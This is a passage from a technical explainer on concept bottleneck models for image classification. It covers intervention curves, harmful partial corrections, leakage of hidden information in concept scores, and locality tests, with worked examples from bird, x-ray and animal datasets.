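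To explain why a bottleneck can help at all, Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the concepts and the label are both noisy weighted sums of the d input numbers. They compared how far an independent bottleneck and a standard model exceed the unavoidable error when there are many training examples:

```
excess error, independent        (k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²
-------------------------   ≤   -------------------
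 excess error, standard             σ_Y² + σ_C²
```

Here k is the number of concepts, and σ_Y² and σ_C² measure the noise in the label and in the concepts. With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1, or one tenth. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the bound rises to about one half. So a few cleanly annotated concepts can make learning easier, at least when the label is a simple function of the inputs.

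The researchers also tested whether a bottleneck makes a network rely less on the background. They cut out each CUB bird and pasted it onto a new scene. For training, they gave each species its own type of scene, so that all robins might appear against the sky. For testing, they shuffled the scenes among the species. The standard network named the wrong species 62.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. They argue that because many species share an attribute such as black wings, it appears against many types of scene in training, and the network is less likely to associate it with one.

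But the concept error roughly doubled, to about 0.07, so the encoders had evidently used the background for some attributes too. The researchers don't expect every set of concepts to protect a network against such changes. Like the tests with altered pixels, this one doesn't show whether the displayed attributes led to the label.

### Replacing a prediction and recomputing the label

An intervention does test this. In the version that Koh and colleagues used, it has four steps:

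1. The model computes the concept scores g(x) and the label f(g(x)) for a test picture.
2. The experimenter replaces one or more scores with the annotated values and leaves the rest as predicted.
3. The label predictor f computes the label again from the edited list. The encoder g doesn't run again, and the picture stays the same.
4. The experimenter repeats this for all test pictures and plots the label error against the number of corrected concepts. The plot is called an intervention curve.

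The test uses the annotations instead of an expert. A fork fails at the third step because its label doesn't depend on the edited list, so its curve is perfectly flat.

On x-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction but best once all ten concepts were correct, as expected, because its label predictor was trained on true concept values.

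The researchers included a control, a joint model with λ set to 0.01, so that training gave far more weight to the grade than to the concepts. Replacing its concept scores with the true ones made the grade slightly worse, because its label predictor had learned to use the scores in a way that no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Corrections also helped less when f was a simple weighted sum than when it was a small three-layer network, although accuracy before any correction was similar. The researchers couldn't explain this difference.

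The test on the bird data required two adjustments. First, people name a wing colour once instead of answering a separate question for each possible colour, so the experimenters corrected related attributes as a group. Second, in the sequential and joint models, f receives raw scores that can take any value, not probabilities between 0 and 1. There is no obvious raw score for "true", so the experimenters set attributes that were present to the 95th percentile of scores on the training pictures and absent ones to the 5th.

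With these rules, corrections substantially reduced the independent model's errors once several groups were correct. They did not improve the joint model, although it was the most accurate of the three chains. When the researchers retrained the joint model so that f received probabilities instead of raw scores, corrections worked, but its label error before any corrections rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

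An experimenter can also enter wrong values on purpose. This is useful when a model's concept predictions are already very accurate, because correcting a right prediction changes little or nothing, so corrections alone offer few chances to see whether the label depends on the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses both kinds of edit, because a model that bypasses its concepts should gain little from correct values and lose little from false ones. When every value was false, one design, LDCBM, lost more accuracy than concept embedding models, which describe each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score.

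### What a changed label shows

If the label changes when someone edits only the concept scores, the label depends on them. If correcting the scores also makes the labels more accurate, f responds to the true values roughly as it should. Both conclusions are about f. Once every concept in a chain has its true value, the picture no longer affects the label. The curve would therefore end at the same point even if g had computed the "beak" score from the tail.

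Correcting all the concepts gives especially flattering results on CUB, because the annotated values come from the species and so supply information about the right answer. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that this reduced the label error to zero on CUB but left about 29% of the labels wrong on SkinCon, a collection of skin disease photographs.

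An experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga shows that editing a network's concept scores can improve its labels even when nothing directly trained those scores to predict the concepts. He assigned 22 internal units of a network with no concept loss to 22 CUB attributes. During training, he sometimes overwrote those units with the true attribute values and penalised the network if it then got the species wrong. Overwriting the units at test time improved the species labels, as it does in a concept bottleneck model.

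He then checked how well the units tracked the attributes when nobody overwrote them. Given one picture with an attribute and one without, the unit was higher for the right picture 81% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. For the scores of an independently trained bottleneck, the figure was 94%. He thinks the 81% suggests that this kind of training encourages units to line up with concepts. The result also means that a network can respond well to corrections even when the values it displays are much less reliable than their names imply. Scores can also carry hidden information, which an intervention curve doesn't measure.

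The test also doesn't show what causes what outside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. A model may use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting its swelling score may improve the prediction, but this doesn't show that swelling causes arthritis. A patient told that the model would have predicted a lower grade without the swelling could easily mistake this statement about the model for medical advice.

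### Which concept to correct first

Users won't check all 112 attributes for every photograph, so the order in which they correct them matters. The order also affects the shape of an intervention curve. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the order on CUB. They had to correct 43 concepts to halve the label error when they chose them at random, but only 12 when they started with those the model was least sure of. The second rule puts a concept with a score of 0.55 before one with 0.98, because 0.55 is close to an even guess.

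Another rule estimates how much each answer would change the label. For every concept, the program computes the label once with the concept set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then weights the two changes by the model's probability for each value. This worked best on SkinCon. With 112 concepts it requires 226 runs of the label predictor, which still costs far less than an expert's time. Starting with the concepts whose scores were furthest from the truth did very well on all the collections, but it can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answers in advance.

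The advantage was smaller for groups of related attributes. Halving the error required correcting 11 of the 28 groups in random order, and 7 when the most uncertain came first. Sharing a fixed total of corrections across many photographs, and giving more to the hard ones, was also more efficient than allowing each photograph the same number.

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, chose questions separately for each picture by combining uncertainty with influence on the label. For one bird in shadow with its wings closed, their program asked about under-tail colour and wing shape, which were hard to see. A fixed order, chosen because it worked best on average, asked about bill shape and wing colour, which the model could infer from the photograph. Choosing per picture worked better than the fixed order on birds, knee x-rays and chest x-rays.

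These differences make models harder to compare. Koh and colleagues corrected the bird attributes in random order and acknowledge that many of their questions were probably irrelevant to the picture. A curve that falls slowly at first may therefore reflect poor questions rather than a weak link between the concepts and the label. Two curves are comparable only if the experimenters used the same rule to choose which concepts to correct.

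### When a correct value makes the label worse

Chauhan and colleagues noticed that entering a true concept sometimes lowered accuracy, even when they chose the order with the right labels in hand. This can happen in a model with a perfect label predictor. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a bird is two-toned. It has two concepts, c1 for a dark crown and c2 for a dark breast, and it answers yes when exactly one of them is true. Logicians write this as y = c1 XOR c2. The bird in the photograph is pale all over but sits in deep shadow, so the encoder reports both the crown and the breast as dark:

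| | Dark crown (c1) | Dark breast (c2) | Two-toned? (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's prediction | 1 | 1 | 0, right |
| After correcting the crown | 0 | 1 | 1, wrong |
| After correcting both | 0 | 0 | 0, right |

The two errors had cancelled each other out, and correcting one exposed the other. A better label predictor wouldn't help, because a bird that really has a pale crown and a dark breast produces the same scores as the half-corrected one.

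Whether correcting one concept helps on average depends on how often the errors occur together. If the model gets each of the two concepts wrong in 10% of pictures, independently, then exactly one is wrong in 18% of pictures (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and the label is wrong in those same pictures. Always correcting the crown reduces the label's error rate to 10%, so the correction helps overall. But if shadows cause both errors together in 10% of pictures, and the errors never occur separately, the label is always right before any correction. Correcting only the crown then makes it wrong in 10% of pictures.

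Shin and colleagues documented other causes in real datasets. One is that some researchers mark an attribute as absent when the photograph doesn't show it. Koh and colleagues describe this rule in their appendix, although their main text says they left such attributes alone. Under this rule, a black tern with its wings hidden gets a zero for "black wings", which makes it look like another species. Shin and colleagues tested the rule using only photographs for which the model had every concept right, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the corrections raised the label error to more than seven times its earlier level.

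The majority vote also mislabels some birds. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones, and the vote labels them all as black. A user who correctly enters "white" for a white-bellied tern may therefore get the wrong species, and would have to enter "black" to get the right one.

On SkinCon, correcting concepts raised the average label error of the sequential and joint models, regardless of the order in which the concepts were corrected. Shin and colleagues suspect that the available concepts provide too little information about the diseases. In their experiments on artificial data, hiding half of the concepts that determined the label raised the error that remained after all the available concepts were corrected from zero to about 13%.

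### Measuring and reducing the harm

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, give this problem a definition. For any set S of concepts, they compare the average label loss before and after replacing the concepts in S with their true values:

```
harm(S) = average loss with S corrected − average loss with nothing corrected
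```

A positive result means the correction does harm. This is called endpoint harm if S contains every concept and partial harm if S contains only some of them. Partial harm is more relevant in practice because users rarely check every concept. In the example of birds in shadow, the endpoint harm is zero and the partial harm is positive.

The new work covers models with a side channel and an incomplete set of concepts, one that doesn't fully determine the label. The side channel's values stay fixed when a user edits the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, one of the work's researchers, had earlier proposed two conditions under which the side channel's extra information should be harmless. The side channel should contain whatever the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts, and information about each concept should stay in that concept's score. He cautioned that meeting these conditions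 wouldn't guarantee this, because the result also depends on the label predictor.

The theorem by Verghese and colleagues shows that correcting a concept can raise the average loss by an arbitrarily large amount, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely. Their proof uses two fair coins, C and U, of which only C is annotated as a concept. The label is the number Y = C + b·U, where b is greater than 1. The encoder predicts C incorrectly with a small probability p. The side channel records only whether U matches the *predicted* value of C, and the label predictor computes U from that record and the predicted value.

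Suppose b = 10, C = 1 and U = 0, so the correct label is 1. The encoder wrongly predicts C = 0, and the side channel records "match". The label predictor therefore computes U = 0 and outputs 0, an error of 1. If a user then corrects C to 1, the side channel still records "match", so the label predictor computes U = 1 and outputs 11, an error of 10. With p = 0.01, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. This harm grows without limit as b increases.

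In this example, however, the correction makes the error larger but not more frequent, because the label is wrong whenever the encoder has misread C, both before and after the correction. The theorem also proves only that such models can exist, and doesn't establish how common they are.

To reduce partial harm, Verghese and colleagues add a penalty to training. They already had a loss from Espinosa Zarlenga, L_int, which is the label loss after every concept has its true value. It places no direct constraint on what happens along the way. Their new monotonic loss, L_mono, penalises every single correction that makes things worse:

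```
L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)
L      = L_task + λ_c · L_concept + λ_int · L_int + λ_mono · L_mono
```

If the loss for a picture goes from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.40 and 0.45 over three corrections, the first adds a penalty of 0.12 and the third adds 0.05. L_int would use only the final 0.45. There are far too many sequences of corrections to check, so at each training step the program samples a few. It picks at random how many concepts are already correct, which ones they are and which one to correct next. The researchers let L_mono change only the side channel and the label predictor. If it could also change the concept scores, the network could lower the penalty by predicting the concepts less accurately.

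They first tried this on artificial data with five annotated concepts and two to fifteen hidden ones, where they could check all 120 orders of correction. Without either extra loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. L_int removed the endpoint harm but not the partial harm, and adding L_mono reduced the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone reduced endpoint harm less than L_int did. When the label depended more on the hidden concepts, endpoint harm was greater and harmful orders were more common.

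On CUB, they chose 80 different sets of 50 attributes, trained three models on each, and tested 512 random orders of correction. Without the extra loss terms, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, correcting them all lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still included a harmful state, and the worst such state raised the loss by 0.0054 on average. Adding L_mono reduced the share of orders with a harmful state to 51.4% and the average worst increase to 0.0004. Label accuracy stayed at about 78% for all three kinds of training. Concept predictions were slightly less accurate with both extra terms than with neither.

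The increases in loss on CUB are small. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right species, so a rise of 0.0198 is equivalent to that probability falling from 0.50 to 0.49, for example. The worst partial harm under L_int is equivalent to a fall from 0.500 to 0.497. An order counted as harmful if any state along it raised the loss by more than a hundred-millionth, so the 91.2% figure sounds more alarming than it is. Some of the harm may also come from wrong "corrections", because this experiment used the attribute labels of individual photographs, including mistakes by the workers who supplied them.

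The small benefit of full correction is more troubling for the explanation. In the models trained with L_int alone, supplying the true values of 50 attributes improved the loss by only 0.0019, perhaps because the side channel already supplied most of the information needed to predict the label. A fork would cause even less harm, because editing its concepts never changes the label. Low harm therefore counts in a model's favour only if corrections also improve its labels by a worthwhile amount.

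Verghese and colleagues note that they sampled corrections at random in both training and testing, whereas a real user would follow some policy. A user who corrects the most uncertain concepts first, as Shin and colleagues recommend, will produce different partly corrected sets of concepts, and the reductions measured for random orders may not hold for them.

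## Hidden information in the concept scores

Editing a concept score shows how the label responds to the new value, but not what information the original score carried. Suppose a collection contains only zebras and tigers. Both animals have stripes, so the true value of "striped" is 1 for every picture. A concept encoder gives zebras a score of 0.99 and tigers a score of 0.90. Both scores round to 1, so concept accuracy is perfect. But the label predictor can compute 100 × score − 95 and answer "zebra" whenever the result is positive. The result is 4 for zebras and −5 for tigers, so every label is correct.

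A user who wants to know why the model labelled one picture "zebra" and the other "tiger" sees "striped" beside both. If she replaces the tiger's 0.90 with the true value of 1, the result becomes 5 and the label changes to "zebra", although she has only confirmed what the model already predicted. The score contains information that the concept's true value doesn't, a problem researchers call leakage.

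### Two forms of leakage

Telling two equally common animals apart takes one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Among the zebras and tigers, the true value of "striped" provides 0 bits because both animals are striped, while the score provides the full bit. Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the average number of bits that knowing A provides about B.

Now add equal numbers of horses and lions, and a second concept, "hoofed":

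| Animal | Striped (true value) | Hoofed (true value) | "Striped" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Tiger | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Lion | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Identifying one of four animals takes 2 bits. The true value of "striped" provides one bit, since it narrows the four animals to two. The score for "striped" provides both, since each animal has its own score. The extra bit is leakage about the label. The score also leaks information about another concept, whether the animal has hoofs. The true value of "striped" doesn't reveal this, because half of the striped animals and half of the plain ones have hoofs.

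Espinosa Zarlenga writes the two forms as inequalities. C_i is the true value of one concept, Ĉ_i its predicted score, C_j the true value of a different concept, and Y the label:

```
leakage about the label:          I(Ĉ_i; Y)    >  I(C_i; Y)       here 2 > 1
leakage about another concept:    I(Ĉ_i; C_j)  >  I(C_i; C_j)     here 1 > 0
```

These inequalities compare totals, so they can miss a score that has lost one piece of information and gained another. Suppose the "striped" score actually detected hooves, with 0.9 for zebras and horses and 0.1 for tigers and lions. It would provide one bit about the animal, as much as the true value of "striped", so checking the first inequality would not reveal the problem. Checking the second would, but only if someone had annotated "hoofed".

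### Why the obvious remedies fall short

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). According to Espinosa Zarlenga's summary of their work, a label predictor that receives probabilities or raw scores can extract information from them about other concepts or the label. One might try to prevent this by training the concept encoder without the labels, or by rounding its scores to 0 or 1.

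Sequential training doesn't use the labels to train the encoder, but the encoder may still give zebras higher stripe scores than tigers, perhaps because their stripes have more contrast, and the label predictor learns from those scores. Independent training offers better protection because the label predictor isn't trained on fractional scores such as 0.90. Espinosa Zarlenga uses an independently trained bottleneck as his example of a model with minimal leakage.

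Researchers call concepts "hard" if the label predictor receives only 0 or 1, and "soft" if it receives probabilities. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues found that hard concepts leak too, though less than soft ones.

Hard concept predictions, which are either 0 or 1, can leak information about the label through their errors. If an encoder often misses the stripes on tigers but never on zebras, a 0 for "striped" is evidence of a tiger. These errors lower concept accuracy, whereas soft scores can leak information without any errors. With many concepts, the drop in accuracy per concept can be small. The CUB models of Koh and colleagues made only a few mistakes per photograph, but if the mistakes differ between species, a label predictor trained on the predicted concepts can use the pattern.

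Some hard bottlenecks also draw each 0 or 1 at random according to the predicted probability, then average the label predictions over many draws. Suppose the predicted probability of "striped" is 0.99 for a zebra and 0.90 for a tiger, and the label predictor gives "zebra" a probability of 0.52 when "striped" is 1 and zero when it is 0. The average is 0.99 × 0.52 = 0.515 for the zebra and 0.90 × 0.52 = 0.468 for the tiger. If these are the only two animals in the collection, both labels are right, because only the zebra's average is above 0.5, even though each draw was a 0 or 1. Both averages are close to 0.5, so little information gets through, but label accuracy doesn't measure how much.

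### Scores for leakage

One can count the bits in the table of animals by hand, but real concept scores are continuous and may be long lists of numbers, so researchers have to estimate the mutual information.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) define a score for each form of leakage. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is leakage of information about the label, and interconcept leakage (ICL) is leakage of information about other concepts. They report that the two scores strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts, and that they outperform earlier measures. The scores are therefore useful for choosing between models before testing corrections. Both require annotated concepts, so ICL can't detect information about unannotated ones.

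Parisini and colleagues applied their framework to concept embedding models. For each concept, such a model computes two lists of numbers from the picture, one for "present" and one for "absent", mixes them according to the concept's probability, and passes the mixture to the label predictor. Because the "present" list depends on the picture, it can differ between a zebra and a tiger even when the model is certain that both are striped. These models therefore leak information about the label by design. The researchers found that they also leak information between concepts, which the design doesn't require.

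Makonnen and colleagues measure what the scores add about the label for someone who already has all the true concept values:

```
I(Y; Ĉ | C)  =  H(Y | C)  −  H(Y | Ĉ, C)
```

H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the true concepts are known, and H(Y | Ĉ, C) is the uncertainty that remains when the scores are also known. To estimate them, the researchers train one new classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. Each classifier's average −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label, estimates the corresponding uncertainty.

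Suppose "striped" is the only annotated concept in the collection of four animals. A classifier that receives its true value can assign the right animal a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms. If the other classifier uses the difference between scores of 0.99 and 0.90 to assign the right animal 0.95, its loss is 0.05. The estimated leakage is then 0.64, close to the true value of 0.69.

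Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data, where they could control the leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 input numbers. Some determined the true concepts, while others influenced only the scores and the label. As more of the inputs determined the true concepts, less information remained to leak, so the estimate should fall. It did in nearly all settings, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees.

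A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. The researchers attribute this to noise and limitations of their implementation. An estimate falls below zero whenever the classifier with more inputs predicts worse than the one with fewer. In the example, this would happen if the second classifier gave the right animal a probability of only 0.45, for a loss of 0.80. The tests also used concept scores constructed by formula rather than predicted by a trained encoder, and the evidence from real bottlenecks is preliminary.

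The measure misses hidden information when the true concepts determine the label. If both "striped" and "hoofed" are annotated, no uncertainty about the animal remains, so the measure is zero even though the "striped" score still reveals whether the animal has hoofs. The measure is also zero on the usual version of CUB, because the majority vote gives every species its own combination of 112 attributes. In other cases, the measure can count information that the model doesn't use. For example, a new XGBoost classifier can distinguish a score of 0.99 from 0.90, but an independently trained label predictor may never have learned to do so.

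Leakage can also be measured by how a model uses concepts in its decision. In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) say leakage occurs when the information behind a decision isn't relevant to it. Their measure, Irrelevant Concept Contribution, concerns how much irrelevant concepts contribute to the label. An example would be a high score for "webbed feet" helping a model to recognise a robin. They report that models can match the best accuracy on commonly used datasets with only relevant concepts contributing positively.

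Such a measure needs a rule for which concepts are relevant. It can also miss information hidden in the score of a relevant concept. "Striped" is relevant to both zebras and tigers, so a classifier that separates them by whether the "striped" score is 0.99 or 0.90 is still using a relevant concept.

### Shuffling the concept labels

One can also test for leakage without estimating information. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly reassigned the concept labels of the training pictures, so a picture of a truck might get the full list of concepts for a frog. Each concept stayed as common as before and occurred with the same other concepts, but the lists were no longer related to the pictures or their labels. Park then retrained each model on these lists and measured its label accuracy. If a model can predict the label only through what its concepts mean, its accuracy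 should fall to chance.

On CIFAR-100, where chance accuracy is 1%, a hard bottleneck and Park's own model, which also uses hard concepts, both fell to 1.0%. A stochastic bottleneck, which models dependencies between concepts by treating their raw scores as correlated random numbers, reached 5.0%. A label-free bottleneck reached 65.3%, about the same as the 64.8% it got with the proper concept labels.

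The label-free bottleneck gets its concepts from a language model and their values from CLIP, a network that scores how well a phrase matches a picture. Its label predictor receives 892 continuous numbers computed from the features of a strong image network. These numbers evidently retain enough information to classify the pictures even when the concept names are meaningless. However, the method normally discards concepts it can't predict well, and Park had to disable this filter because it would have removed every concept. The 65.3% result therefore shows that the layer can carry label information, but the complete method would not have displayed these concepts as an explanation.

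A second check in the same work compares accuracy before and after revealing the true concepts. On CIFAR-10, revealing 50 of 143 concepts raised the hard bottleneck's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% but lowered the label-free bottleneck's from 86.7% to 77.8%. The "true" values also came from CLIP. Part of the label-free model's drop may be due to poor replacements, because Park replaced each of its scores with the average score of training pictures that had the same concept value.

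The shuffling test requires retraining, so it tests a way of building models more than any particular model. A model can pass and still leak, because an encoder trained separately from the label predictor behaves differently once the concept labels are shuffled. It can then learn little except how common each concept is, and it gives nearly the same scores to every picture. Trained on the correct concept labels, the same encoder might give zebras 0.99 and tigers 0.90. The test also measures only label accuracy, so it can't detect whether one concept's score contains information about another.

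### The price of removing leakage

Using hard concepts reduced accuracy only slightly in Park's comparison. The hard bottleneck classified 67.3% of CUB photographs correctly, and the soft one 67.5%. The difference was 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100.

Rounding discards useful information about how concepts occur together. A bird with a black crown usually has a black throat, so confirming the crown also gives evidence about the throat. In an ordinary bottleneck, however, the throat's score stays the same when a user confirms the crown. Park's model represents such dependencies explicitly through latent classes, which are typical combinations of concepts that it learns without species labels.

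For example, suppose a picture is equally likely to belong to a class of mostly black birds or a class of pale ones. Black crowns and black throats each have a probability of 0.9 in the black class and 0.1 in the pale class. Confirming a black crown raises the probability of the black class from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of a black throat then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The concepts in Park's model share information through probabilities that a user can inspect. The model classified 72.4% of CUB photographs correctly.

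A leakage penalty keeps the scores soft and adds a term to the training loss that grows with the amount of unwanted information in them. In the example, it would push the scores for zebras and tigers together until "striped" meant the same for both. Almudévar and colleagues propose a loss of this general kind.

Neither rounding nor a penalty can supply a missing concept. If "striped" is the only annotated concept among the four animals, a model without leakage can only guess between zebra and tiger, and between horse and lion, so it will be right half the time. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a concept set complete if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the picture X adds almost no information about the label Y once the concepts C are known. "Striped" alone is incomplete because the picture still adds one bit.

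He argues that incomplete concept sets are normal in practice because annotation is expensive and designers can't foresee every concept a future task will need. Collecting concepts automatically doesn't solve the problem, since label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

To measure the loss of accuracy, he trained models on CUB with only seven of the 28 attribute groups, which left 22 attributes. The independent bottleneck correctly identified just 47.6% of the birds. With fewer attributes, the models that limit leakage about the label lost more accuracy than the others.

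A side channel carries information that the named concepts leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues proposed one version, the hybrid bottleneck, which adds unnamed outputs to the concept scores. The "striped" score then no longer has to distinguish zebras from tigers, because an unnamed output can do so. But ordinary training doesn't stop the unnamed outputs from recording stripes as well, and the label predictor may then ignore the "striped" score. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore counts a side channel as another route for leakage.

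### The case for benign leakage

His position is that designers of models with incomplete concept sets should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, the ones that Verghese and colleagues examined in their theorem. Both assume that one can divide each concept's representation into a part C̄_i, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a residual R_i, which holds everything else:

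```
sufficiency:    I(Y; R | C)                ≈  I(Y; X | C)
localisation:   I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i)     ≈  I(Y; C_i | C_−i)
```

R stands for all the residuals together, and "−i" for all concepts except the i-th. Sufficiency means the residuals supply what the concepts leave out. Localisation requires each concept's own part to contribute as much as the concept's true value would.

Suppose again that "striped" is the only annotated concept. A residual that records whether the animal has hoofs meets both conditions, because it provides the missing bit and "striped" still provides the other. A residual that records the animal's name meets the first condition but fails the second. The label predictor can already identify the animal from the residual, so "striped" adds 0 bits when it should add 1, and correcting "striped" may have no effect.

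To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga trains models with L_int, the label loss after someone has corrected every concept. He proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising this loss is the same as maximising the information in the residual. The assumptions are that corrections leave the residual unchanged and that the label predictor is flexible enough to use whatever it receives. The lowest loss it can reach is then

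```
H(Y | C, R)  =  H(Y | C)  −  I(Y; R | C)
```

Training can't change H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the concepts C are known, because it depends only on the data. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C), the information R contains about the label beyond what the concepts provide.

The proof doesn't cover localisation. A residual that records the animal's name would bring L_int to zero just as well as one that records hoofs. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training favours the hoofs because networks tend to learn the simpler of two solutions. The label predictor already receives the correct value of "striped" during training, so encoding stripes in the residual would be redundant. This hypothesis has some support, since a network that had put everything into the residual wouldn't benefit from corrections.

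His experiments with the 22 CUB attributes show that leakage alone doesn't determine whether corrections help. Concept embedding models and hybrids with a small side channel benefited from corrections about as much as the independent bottleneck, or more. A jointly trained bottleneck with raw scores, a hybrid with 500 unnamed outputs, and concept embedding models trained without random corrections hardly benefited at all. These three models did improve with corrections when he used all 112 attributes, so the missing attributes were part of the problem. Adding L_int made all three respond well to corrections even with only 22 attributes.

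It also matters whether a correction erases the hidden information. In a concept embedding model, correcting "striped" to 1 selects the "present" list computed from that picture, so any information about hoofs in the list survives. In a soft bottleneck, the correction overwrites the 0.90 and erases the information it carried. Espinosa Zarlenga observed this on animal pictures, using only nine of their 85 attributes. With L_int, a jointly trained soft bottleneck began with better label accuracy than the independent one, but its accuracy fell as he corrected its concepts.

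These findings can be consistent with those of Parisini and colleagues, who found that leakage scores predict how models respond to corrections. That relation may hold across models trained in the usual ways but not for models trained specifically to work with corrected concepts. Verghese and colleagues also showed, with their two-coin proof, that corrections can be harmful even when leakage is benign.

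### Can a reader still reconstruct the decision?

Espinosa Zarlenga also disputes that leakage makes models less interpretable. He compared the independent bottleneck with a hybrid that had 500 unnamed outputs beside its 22 concepts and was trained with L_int:

| | Independent bottleneck | Hybrid with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| How often the score is higher for a picture with the attribute than for one without | 93.9% | 93.7% |
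| Shared top-five weights with an independent bottleneck | 4.45 | 4.31 |

For the last row, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in each model, then counted how many were on both lists when he compared two models. Two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45 of the five on average. The hybrid shared 4.31 with an independent one, although its five came from 522 inputs. Without L_int, the hybrid shared only 2.01. He concludes that the hybrid uses the concepts much as a model without leakage does, and asks why one should count as interpretable and the other not.

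The comparison shows that the hybrid still uses its concepts, but gives little evidence of how much the label depends on everything else. Five concepts with a weight of 2 can add at most 10 to a species' total, while 500 unnamed outputs with a weight of 0.1 can add 50 if each has a value of 1. Their values can also be larger than 1, since they aren't limited to the range of a probability. The accuracy figures are better evidence. The hybrid classified about 26 more photographs in every hundred correctly than the independent bottleneck, with equally good concept scores, so many of the extra correct labels must have depended on the side channel.

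The main objection to leakage is that someone who reads the concepts can no longer reconstruct how the model reached its label. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that if a model's concept set is incomplete, the concepts can't fully explain its predictions even without leakage.

This reply confuses explaining why an animal is a tiger with explaining why a model gave it a particular label. With "striped" as the only concept, nothing in a model's display can explain why an animal is a tiger. But if a hard bottleneck rounds its scores and labels every striped animal "zebra", a reader who sees "striped: yes" can work out the label, even when it is wrong. The leaky model correctly outputs "tiger", but the reader can't work out why. Leakage therefore removes a faithful account of the model's own decision, which an incomplete but leak-free chain still provides.

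His practical argument is stronger. Few people would use a model that misidentifies half of the birds just because its mistakes are easy to trace. He points out that experts' explanations are often partial too, and that a user can still correct the concepts in a well-trained leaky model. The hybrid is the better choice for someone who wants an accurate label and a way to contribute her own observations. But an auditor who has to establish that a decision rested only on approved criteria can't accept 500 unnamed outputs, however accurate the labels are.

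Hidden information may consist of accidental cues, such as the grass behind the zebras, which no longer predict the label when the setting changes. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this safety concern legitimate but common to neural networks in general, so he doesn't try to refute it. In a bottleneck, though, a user who sees a score named "striped" wouldn't know that it also depends on the grass.

Designers can reduce the problem by displaying the named information separately from the rest. If the label predictor adds up weighted inputs, the display can show one subtotal for the concepts and another for the side channel. For the tiger, a reader might see that "striped" ruled out the horse and the lion, and that unnamed information decided between the tiger and the zebra. She would then know which part of the decision the concepts don't explain, but not what the unnamed information was.

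## Whether a prediction comes from the image region it names

Suppose a classifier displays "white tail" and then names the species. It may have identified the bird from its white tail, or it may have recognised the species from the head and reported the tail that such birds usually have. In both cases the displayed concept can be correct and the label can depend on it, but only in the first did the classifier recognise the part before the species. Researchers distinguish the two cases by testing for locality, which means that a classifier predicts a concept only from the image region where that concept appears.

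### How species-level labels reward guessing

The usual CUB experiments give every photograph of a species the same attribute labels, which encourages a network to infer tail colour from the species. Suppose the majority vote labels a species white-tailed, but among its 30 training photographs, a branch hides the tail in six and the tail looks brown in two others. A network that relied on the tail would have no evidence in six photographs and misleading evidence in two. Recognising the species would let a network match the label in all 30, so training favours that strategy.

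Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, point out that male and female mallards share one list of attributes in this data, although they look different. Where the sexes differ, a network can't match that list from the bird's colours, so it has to learn that both are mallards.

Saralajew and colleagues looked for this effect in a network designed to limit how much species information its concept scores carry. They found the point in each photograph where a concept's score peaked and compared it with the annotated position of the part. After training on species-level labels, the network predicted body, wing and tail attributes mostly from the head, which is especially useful for telling species apart. They also ran a stricter test of whether the peak lay closer to the right part than to another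 part with the same attribute, as when a bird has both a white tail and a white belly. It did in 51.9% of cases with species-level labels, which is close to chance, and in only slightly more, 56.9%, with labels for individual photographs.

### What saliency maps show

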